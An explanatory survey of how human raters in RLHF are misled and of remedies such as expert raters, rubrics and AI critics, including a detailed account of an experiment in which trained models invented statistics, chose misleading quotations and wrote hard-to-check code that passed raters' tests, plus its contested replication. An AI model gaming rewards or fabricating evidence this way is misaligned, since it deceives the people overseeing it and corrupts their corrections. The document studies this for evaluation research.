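# Expert raters, detailed rubrics and AI critics as remedies for misled human evaluators

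## How human ratings train a model, and how rating errors are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when people can usually recognize a good output, such as a helpful answer or a readable summary, but nobody can write a formula for one. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as one component of post-training, the stages that turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

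RLHF depends on raters who can tell good outputs from bad ones, but raters sometimes approve wrong answers. Training then rewards the policy (the model being trained) for producing more answers of that kind. Developers use three main remedies: hiring raters with expertise in the subject, replacing the rater's overall impression with a written list of criteria, and giving the rater an AI model that points to errors or evidence. A remedy's apparent effect depends a good deal on which errors one counts.

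### From ratings to a trained model

RLHF has three steps, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it. Developers first sample outputs from the policy and ask people to rate them. A rating can be a verdict on a single answer or a score, but most often it is a choice between two answers to the same prompt. (The chosen answer may only be the less wrong of the two.)

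Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the ratings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and training adjusts it until its scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the last step, the policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers often repeat the cycle with new ratings.

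No person rates anything in the last step. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used about 31,000 prompts there, and the algorithm needs scores for the policy's answers as the policy changes, far faster than people could supply them. The reward model stands in for the raters, and it is an imperfect stand-in. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the reward model's score keeps climbing while the quality of the answers, measured independently, peaks and then declines. Developers usually restrain this by subtracting a penalty from the score:

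reward = score − λ × (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is normally the policy before reinforcement learning. The distance, called KL divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy can move, whether towards better answers or towards answers that merely score well.

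### Correctness, approval and the proxy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for three quantities. The first is correctness, which is what the developer wants. The second is the human rating, typically given by one person under time pressure. The third is the score that training maximizes, a cheap automatic proxy for the human rating. The proxy inherits the raters' weaknesses and has others of its own.

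Researchers can't observe correctness directly, so they use a reference label, the best verdict available. It may come from several experts without a time limit or from a thorough set of program tests. Reference labels also contain mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong.

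Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. A policy can do this by exploiting differences between the reward model and the raters' judgments, for instance by repeating rare words that the reward model happens to score highly. A person who reads the output would notice this at once. A policy can also exploit differences between the raters' judgments and the truth. This is more serious because a developer who spot-checks the results may be fooled in the same way as the raters. Wen and colleagues found that time-limited raters approved a larger share of wrong answers after ordinary RLHF than before it.

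Casper and colleagues describe an older experiment that didn't involve language. People rated how well a simulated robotic hand grasped an object, but they saw only flat images of the three-dimensional scene. Training taught the hand to move between the object and the raters' viewpoint, where it seemed to be in the right place. The raters reported what they saw quite accurately, and the reward model was trained on those reports.

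### Counting the errors

Approval is a rater's verdict that an output is correct or good, and the approval rate is the share of outputs that receive it. The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs on which the rater's verdict differs from the reference label. The false positive rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that raters approve, and the false negative rate is the share of *correct* outputs that they reject.

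Subtracting correctness from approval is a simpler but flawed way to measure how often raters are misled, as an invented example shows. Of 100 answers, 60 are correct. Raters approve 54 of the correct answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. With a remedy in place, they approve 52 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones.

| | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 74% | 62% |
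| Approval minus correctness | 14 points | 2 points |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 10 |
| Correct answers rejected | 6 | 8 |
| Evaluation error rate | 26% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 25% |

The remedy halved the number of false positives, but raters now reject two more good answers than before, so total errors fell by less than a third, from 26 to 18. The difference between approval and correctness fell by six-sevenths, which overstates the improvement.

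Approval minus correctness equals false positives *minus* false negatives, so the two kinds of mistake cancel. The evaluation error rate counts false positives *plus* false negatives. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, and raters approve 40 of those and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, approval equals correctness even though the raters are wrong about 40 answers. A remedy that makes raters stricter about all answers can therefore eliminate the difference between approval and correctness without making anyone better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

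A weakness of the evaluation error rate is that it depends on the quality of the answers. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, raters who approve half of those and make no other mistakes have an error rate of only 5%. The false positive rate avoids this problem, but comparing two policies fairly still requires questions of similar difficulty. Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

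### Random errors and consistent errors

None of these rates shows whether the errors have anything in common, and for training that matters more than their number. Suppose first that they are random, so that a rater's chance of slipping depends on whether the answer is correct and on nothing else about it. In the example without the remedy, a correct answer wins approval 90% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. Any single rating may mislead, but over many ratings correct answers earn more, and the policy still moves towards them. The strength of the signal is the difference between the two approval rates:

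J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Here J is 0.4, and the remedy raises it to about 0.62. When J is zero, the ratings carry no information about correctness, and when it is negative, they train the policy to favor incorrect answers.

Policies can tolerate a lot of such noise. In an experiment surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a small model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. But another model in the same work collapsed when 30% were reversed, and random errors can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed.

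Now suppose that all 20 approved wrong answers contain an invented quotation and none of the 20 rejected ones do. The false positive rate is still 50%, but the reward model can learn that invented quotations predict approval, and the policy can then learn to produce them. Once every wrong answer contains one, the false positive rate is 100%, although the raters are judging exactly as they did before. Collecting more ratings does not help, because they only confirm the pattern. *CleanRM* (2026) formalizes this by letting the chance that a rating is reversed vary from answer to answer. Where that chance is high, a reward model trained in the ordinary way memorizes the corrupted rating instead of the true preference.

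Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using an automatic checker in place of human raters. They trained small models on arithmetic problems and deliberately built faults into the checker. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed final performance. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model still reasoned mostly correctly, but it added the word and stopped improving too early. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the model began to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in that run fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a faultless checker.

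Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" compared with ratings from AI models, meaning its errors are more random and less consistent. Some bias remains, however, and the same book lists raters' preference for long answers, tidy formatting and flattery among the faults that pass easily into the finished model. Casper and colleagues add that haste and inattention can produce mistakes that many raters share, as well as random ones. Confirmation bias, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues study in *Confirmation Bias*, is another source of systematic error.

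Comparing individual ratings with majority votes gives a rough measure of how much error raters share, since a majority vote removes scattered mistakes and leaves shared ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with an average of five or six ratings per sentence. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Most of the shortfall presumably comes from sentences that tend to mislead raters in general.

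### Three causes of error and three remedies

Raters make some errors because they lack knowledge. A rater who has never studied pharmacology cannot see that the dose in a fluent answer is ten times too high, however carefully they read it. Hiring raters trained in the field addresses this cause, but it does less to prevent the errors experts make when they rush. Casper and colleagues also class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF, arguing that people can misjudge such tasks even with full information and plenty of time.

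Vague standards cause a different problem. Two raters who agree about every fact in an answer may still give it different holistic ratings (a single overall score or preference) because they disagree about how much a missing warning should count, and a confident tone can make up for an omission without either rater noticing. A rubric replaces the overall impression with written criteria, usually weighted, which the grader applies one at a time; a checklist is a simple rubric. Lambert reprints a rubric for grading answers to a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Its criteria include that the answer names exactly five, and that each comes from a different culture and period. In training, the grader is usually a model, called the verifier, which decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The resulting score does not reflect any strengths or faults that the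 rubric's writer failed to include.

A rater may also have the knowledge and a clear standard but still miss the one faulty line in a long program. A critic is a model that addresses this problem by writing comments that point out errors in another model's output. Critics are one form of what Jain and colleagues call rater assistance, which also includes tools that do part of the rating task, such as searching for evidence. Critics bring two new sources of error. One is the hallucinated problem, where the critic reports an error that does not exist, which can lead a rater to reject a good answer. The other is over-reliance, where the rater follows the AI's help when it is wrong and does worse than without it. If every rater consults the same critic, they will share its mistakes, and a majority vote will not remove them.

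### Two tests of a remedy

The simpler way to test any of these remedies is to keep the answers and reference labels the same, change only how people rate, and compare the error rates. This shows whether the remedy helps raters judge those answers more accurately.

The harder test is to train a policy against the improved rating and then measure how often its answers are correct. A remedy can pass the first test and fail this one, because training changes the answers that raters see. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this point about debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. People may be wrong about only a small fraction of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions that fall mostly within that fraction. *Automated Alignment is Harder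 Than You Think* (2026) expects the same problem in research done by AI agents, where optimization would mainly leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In the worked example, a policy would learn to imitate the 10 wrong answers that raters still approve.

The direct evidence that the two tests can give different results comes from automatic checkers. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the true value with one that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker made strictly fewer errors at the start but trained the worse model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a checker's false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. In another, a checker that was far more accurate than the alternative on fixed answers improved the trained policy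 by only 0.8 points. The effects may differ in size with human raters, but the mechanism requires only errors that are consistent enough for a model to learn, and human raters make those too.

The second test requires a measure of correctness that was not used in training, since the reward can rise whether the policy becomes more accurate or more convincing. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting such a measure beside the training reward, together with the false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

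## Wrong answers that passed time-limited raters: an experiment and its failed replication

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) used human raters to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch, and found a large effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) later reported that, in the reading task, the training code had cut most of each story from the policy's input and never showed the story to the reward model. When Chandna and colleagues restored the stories in one of the three set-ups, training made the model more accurate. The effect may still be real, but its size is in doubt, and some of it may have little to do with the raters' skill.

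### The experiment

Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after RLHF on two tasks. The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with its problem, an average of 34 tests. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

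The reading model went through RLHF in two separate runs. One used a task-specific reward model trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The other used a general reward model trained on 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers.

For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule instead. It rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program. The rule's rewards correlated with human ratings at 0.59, nearly as strongly as human ratings correlated with each other (0.63).

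To rate the reading answers, the researchers hired 35 freelancers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, all native English speakers. They had three minutes per question and could see the full passage and the model's argument. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had started with 45 candidates for reading and 20 for programming, and dropped those who agreed blindly with the model, were careless or submitted what looked like ChatGPT's work. They paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell raters which version of the model had written an output. Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct, and the researchers counted only answers above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

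### What the raters approved

For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected ratings of both versions' outputs. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose in all of them.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
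| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A rater who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time. After training with the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than that.

The change in approval understates how many more mistakes the readers made in that run, because the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled. If correctness stayed flat, false positives minus false negatives rose by 6.0 points and their sum by 15.6, so per 100 answers the readers approved about 11 more wrong ones and rejected about 5 more correct ones. In programming, by the same calculation, nearly all of the increase came from false positives.

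Error rates rose for most raters, so a few gullible ones don't explain the result. They rose for 71% of the readers under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general one and 90% of the programmers, though with only ten programmers that last result is barely significant (p = 0.049). The raters also put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

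Wen and colleagues also trained models with the reference label as the reward and had people rate answers to a subset of 160 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased far less than in the main runs. This suggests that flaws in the rewards, more than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers convincing.

### How the outputs misled people

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but afterwards raters found it more convincing. In one wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals, the trained model made up economic statistics, which the rater cited as the reason for agreeing.

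Real quotations could mislead too. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both before and after training, the model wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story in support. The rater dismissed the earlier model's quotation as irrelevant but accepted the ones the trained model selected. The trained model also argued consistently for one side, whereas the earlier model sometimes argued for option A and then concluded B.

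In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the earlier version's typically failed the first. In one pair, the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the trained model's only 26.8%. The earlier version's program put the crucial check in a separate function, which made its mistake easy to find. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions instead, so the rater relied on test cases, all of which the program passed. This is roughly what the rule had rewarded, since a program earned full marks for passing two easy tests, however it did on the others.

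Wen and colleagues tried to detect bad programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad ones, but it did hardly better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

### What the training code left out

Wen and colleagues called the effect "unintended" because, by their account, they had used a standard RLHF pipeline and done nothing to encourage deception. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable rewards, accepted this account and called the result a "real-world demonstration" of its own argument.

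Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to extend the experiment. They reran the reading task with the general reward and reproduced its training results: the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. Even the published starting model, before any RLHF, answered B 88.5% of the time.

The cause was in the code, which cut the stories off after 482 tokens, although the average passage is more than ten times as long. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer from, and for about 86 to 88% of the examples it was not. On those questions, the policy could only guess and then argue for its guess.

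The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story, so it could not tell an invented quotation from a real one. It could score only how the argument sounded. Errors from scoring this way are consistent, so a policy can learn to exploit them.

### The corrected run and its limits

Chandna and colleagues then trained a model, giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. This required a newer base model, Llama 3.1, because the original couldn't process such long texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

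To isolate the effect of the stories, they kept the new model and instructions but cut the texts again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story clearly mattered for learning to answer correctly. Its effect on reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls, is less clear, because that pattern disappeared even with the cut stories. This suggests that the new model or the new instructions were at least partly responsible for the change, so their claim that the missing text was *entirely* responsible for the hacking goes further than their test supports. Their definition is also too narrow to include a policy that stays at chance while its arguments grow more persuasive, although Wen and colleagues had reported rising approval with flat correctness.

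The larger gap is that no people rated the new outputs. A model that is right 72% of the time could still give more convincing wrong answers than before on the other 28% of questions. Chandna and colleagues argue that a policy must generally exploit the reward model before it can mislead people. This is plausible, but they did not measure the false positive rate. They also reran only one of the three set-ups, on a tight academic budget that allowed one run at a time, with each run taking about three days on eight high-end graphics processors.

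The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not test whether this explained most of the effect, but they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if it did.

### The original team's reply

The same post includes a reply from the original team, who stand by their claim. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a model in which researchers deliberately create the conditions for a fault so they can study it. They say the rewards were flawed by design but the deception was unintended, because they neither instructed the model to deceive nor rewarded deception directly. They add that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading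 labs may still have to do it. They write that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document.

That last argument has some merit, since raters often do judge answers without reading the source. But the paper presented its pipeline as ordinary practice, so the argument describes a different experiment. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions the missing text, which is almost right. The exception is a table in the appendix that lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, so a reader would probably assume the list was abbreviated.

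The reply also draws support from earlier work in which human judges had no access to the story, including *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The verdicts used for the task-specific reward came from that study. Unlike the reward model, the study's judges had help from software that marked which quotations really occurred in the story and, in some conditions, from a second AI model that argued the other side.

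### Missing information and missing minutes

The judges in that study could not read the story. With only the question and two possible answers, they were right 60% of the time. A single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, raised this to 78%, and two advisers arguing for opposing answers raised it to 88%. People who can read the story reach about 89%, although that figure comes from majority votes in another study with four options per question. Khan and colleagues also found that selecting a lone adviser's most persuasive arguments made an AI judge less accurate, whereas more persuasive arguments made it more accurate when there were two advisers.

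Time matters at least as much as expertise. To build the reading dataset *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had one pool of crowd workers answer questions under two conditions. With 45 seconds to search the passage, the workers chose the right option out of four 48.2% of the time. Without a time limit, their answers matched the reference label 91.2% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because question writers earned bonuses for questions that hurried readers got wrong, and the workers' own untimed votes helped set the label. But expertise cannot explain the difference, because both figures come from the same pool of workers.

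Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes for passages averaging nearly 4,000 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Even before RLHF, they misjudged more than 40% of answers, which is close to chance, and RLHF raised that error rate by another 7 to 16 percentage points.

Other studies with human participants support parts of this account without settling how large the effect is:

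- Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave contractors 45 seconds to check solutions to school mathematics problems. The contractors became slower and less accurate as OpenAI trained the model purely for correct final answers. Its solutions had grown long and eventually almost unintelligible, so outputs can become harder to judge even when nothing rewards persuasion.
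- *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with sufficient time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of material. Among those with enough time, however, participants who had an AI model available throughout scored lower on trustworthiness than those who had none (34.0% against 44.3%).
- *RLHS* (2025) had people rate a shopping assistant immediately and again after learning more about the outcome of their decision. This tests the effect of withheld information directly, but on satisfaction and not on whether raters can recognize a wrong answer.

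Nobody appears to have repeated the human ratings with a corrected version of the training. Until someone does, the 24-point rise in false positives is best read as an example of what can happen when a reward model scores arguments it cannot check, not as an estimate for RLHF in general.

### What this means for the remedies

Some of these errors are fairly cheap to fix. Before hiring specialists, a developer can give the policy, the reward model and the raters the document that settles the question. This takes more computing power but no extra skill from the raters. Giving raters enough time to finish the passage also requires no specialist, but it costs more because it would roughly quintuple the paid time per rating.

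The reading task provides little evidence about expertise, because the answers are in the passage and a literature professor with three minutes would face much the same problem as the freelancers. The programming task is harder to interpret. An experienced competitive programmer might have thought of the unusual inputs that broke the trained model's programs, but the students might have found them too, given an hour instead of ten minutes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare raters of different ability, and they did not vary the time limit either. To separate the effects of expertise and time, an experiment would need to show the same programs to specialists and non-specialists, with and without a time limit.

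## Specialists and non-specialists judging the same answers

Several studies have given specialists and non-specialists the same material, though most measure something slightly different from rating. The best known is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions and tried to make them impossible to solve by searching the web.

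### Answering graduate-level science questions

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or pursuing a PhD in the relevant field chose the right option 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field reached only 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. Random guessing would give 25%, so if people guess at random when they don't know an answer, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%.

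On GPQA, half an hour with a search engine did little to make up for non-specialists' lack of training. Extra time was enough in the QuALITY reading task, but there the answer was in the passage. GPQA probably shows close to the largest advantage specialists can have, because its question writers aimed for questions that non-specialists would fail.

This applies even more to GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions that developers now use to test models. It includes only questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, so the selection guarantees a wide gap between the two groups. The 65% and 34% figures are for the full set, though Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* attributes them to this subset.

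OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, and GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3%. A rater checking 1,000 answers at that level has to find about 37 wrong ones. A specialist who mistakenly rejects one correct answer in ten would also throw out about 96 good answers.

Rating also differs from answering because the rater sees a proposed answer, usually with an argument for it. This can make the job easier, since a non-specialist who couldn't work out the product of a chemical reaction may still notice that an argument contradicts itself. Even an unreliable adviser made Khan and colleagues' judges more accurate. But a confident argument for a wrong option may also persuade a specialist who would have chosen correctly alone. GPQA measures what raters know beforehand, so other experiments have to test how well they apply that knowledge after reading a fluent wrong answer.

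### Crowdworkers and an assertive tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how people judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. They hired crowdworkers who were native English speakers with perfect approval ratings from earlier jobs. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a refusal to answer, irrelevant material or a factual mistake.

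Across 900 texts, refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less, so training on such scores would penalize a policy only slightly for getting facts wrong.

Asking about each error separately did not fully solve the problem. The researchers slipped in texts that responded to a different prompt. These were off topic but should have been just as accurate as other texts from the same model, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The workers still marked them as less factual, apparently because their poor impression of the whole text influenced how they rated its accuracy. Listing criteria separately in a rubric may therefore not be enough to make raters judge them independently.

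In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously. Because this could also change the number of actual errors, the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

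Hosking and colleagues rightly put "expert" in quotation marks when they describe their own annotations. They are researchers in language technology, and few of these texts required specialist knowledge. They differed from the crowdworkers mainly in how carefully they checked, and they knew what the experiment was testing. Their comparison is good evidence that hurried or indifferent readers give assertive texts too much credit, but it can't show whether knowledge of a subject would prevent this.

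The same work has some early evidence that RLHF may make models more assertive. Assertiveness and overall quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68), and Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than Cohere's Command models at the same quality score. The models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. Still, raters' preference for assertive writing is a consistent error that a policy can learn to exploit.

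### Physicians who saw wrong advice

A physician deciding whether to accept a model's diagnosis does much the same job as a specialist rater, so medical experiments are the closest available test of whether expertise protects people from being misled by errors in fluent answers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations on three of the cases for 22 physicians and left all six recommendations unaltered for the other 22.

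| | Unaltered advice (22 physicians) | Errors in half the cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Only half the cases contained an error, so the average understates the harm from the errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the unaltered cases, its first-choice accuracy on the altered cases was about 62%.

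The trial had no group that worked without AI, which makes the result harder to interpret. The first group had good advice, so a physician who ignored every wrong recommendation would still tend to score lower than one in that group. Some of the difference may therefore come from lacking good advice rather than from over-reliance.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each physician first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw answers from an AI system called CORA with citations from the medical literature, judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could revise their own answers.

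The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. If this is treated as a rating experiment, the false positive rate was about 35% among people who had just answered correctly.

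In 15 of the 17 cases, the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer. Physicians who thought this kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no citation supported the wrong answer. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who were already half persuaded may have read the citations generously, or the wrong answers that seemed to have support may have been more plausible.

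In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, into four groups and gave everyone the same 20 cases with images. One group worked without AI, while the other three also saw GPT-4's output in different formats, including the mistakes it naturally made.

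| What the radiologists saw | Group size | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | | | |
| One diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

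The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. The last column counts every match with GPT-4's wrong diagnosis (in the third group, the first diagnosis on the list), including matches by radiologists who would have made the same mistake without GPT-4. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so the difference between the list and reasoning formats may be partly due to the cases themselves.

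With those reservations, the format seems to matter a lot. Radiologists can compare each step in a chain of reasoning with what they know, but they can check little in a ranked list. Subspecialists judging cases from their own field gained 13.0 points from the step-by-step version, about the same as radiologists in general. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those it was helping.

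Unlike these studies, an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues compared how people with more and less expertise responded to the same wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarizes it. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

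| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost identically. When they were wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The suggestions were categories without any argument, so the experiment can't show what effect fluent prose would have had.

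*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* suggests that the benefit of a model's help also depends on expertise. The model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The gains shrank markedly when the model's output was biased.

A warning can restore some of the lost accuracy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's typical accuracy on medical tests and, for each case, a traffic light summarizing the ratings of three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence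 interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The two groups had the same level of expertise, so the improvement came from the added information, much of it from other AI models.

### Errors that specialists do not look for

The physicians in these experiments worked with questions that someone else had chosen. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged answers about papers they had written themselves, so they knew the material well.

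In the first phase, two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and a small open model, Mixtral, answered them. The scientists and a developer on the team who specializes in language technology then labeled the faults they saw in the answers. Of the 49 labels, both sides used 20, only the scientists used 15 and only the developer used 14. In one answer about testing an array of microphones, both noticed that important information was missing, but only the scientist saw that the model had mixed up the order of the tests. The developer paid more attention to how well the model had extracted information from the text.

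In the second phase, ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each read answers to 12 questions about three of their own papers and commented freely. All ten noticed places where the model had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed wrong details. But only one noticed false citation information (invented authors, dates, journals or page numbers), and that scientist caught it by chance, after seeing an error in their own name.

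The researchers then gave the scientists a list of questions about specific kinds of error. With this list, many more scientists found false citation details (eight according to the paper's table, five according to its text). They already knew the correct details, since the papers were their own, but had been focusing on the science. Some of the improvement may have come from reading the answers a second time. Still, a checklist is a cheaper way to fix this problem than a better-qualified rater. Experienced programmers also miss bugs that researchers have deliberately inserted into code.

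### A collection of known errors

In most rating experiments, a rater who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason counts as correct, even though that rater has not found the error and may well approve the next answer that contains it. To check whether raters found the real error, researchers need wrong answers whose exact faults are already known.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of this kind, one each for medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and a mixed one that includes surgery, US law and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long solutions, some correct and some flawed, with specialists' notes on the location or nature of the errors. The flaws in the medical exam answers are models' own mistakes on questions selected to be hard. Specialists wrote the flawed solutions to the science questions, which come from GPQA Diamond,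 while models produced both the correct and the flawed mathematics solutions.

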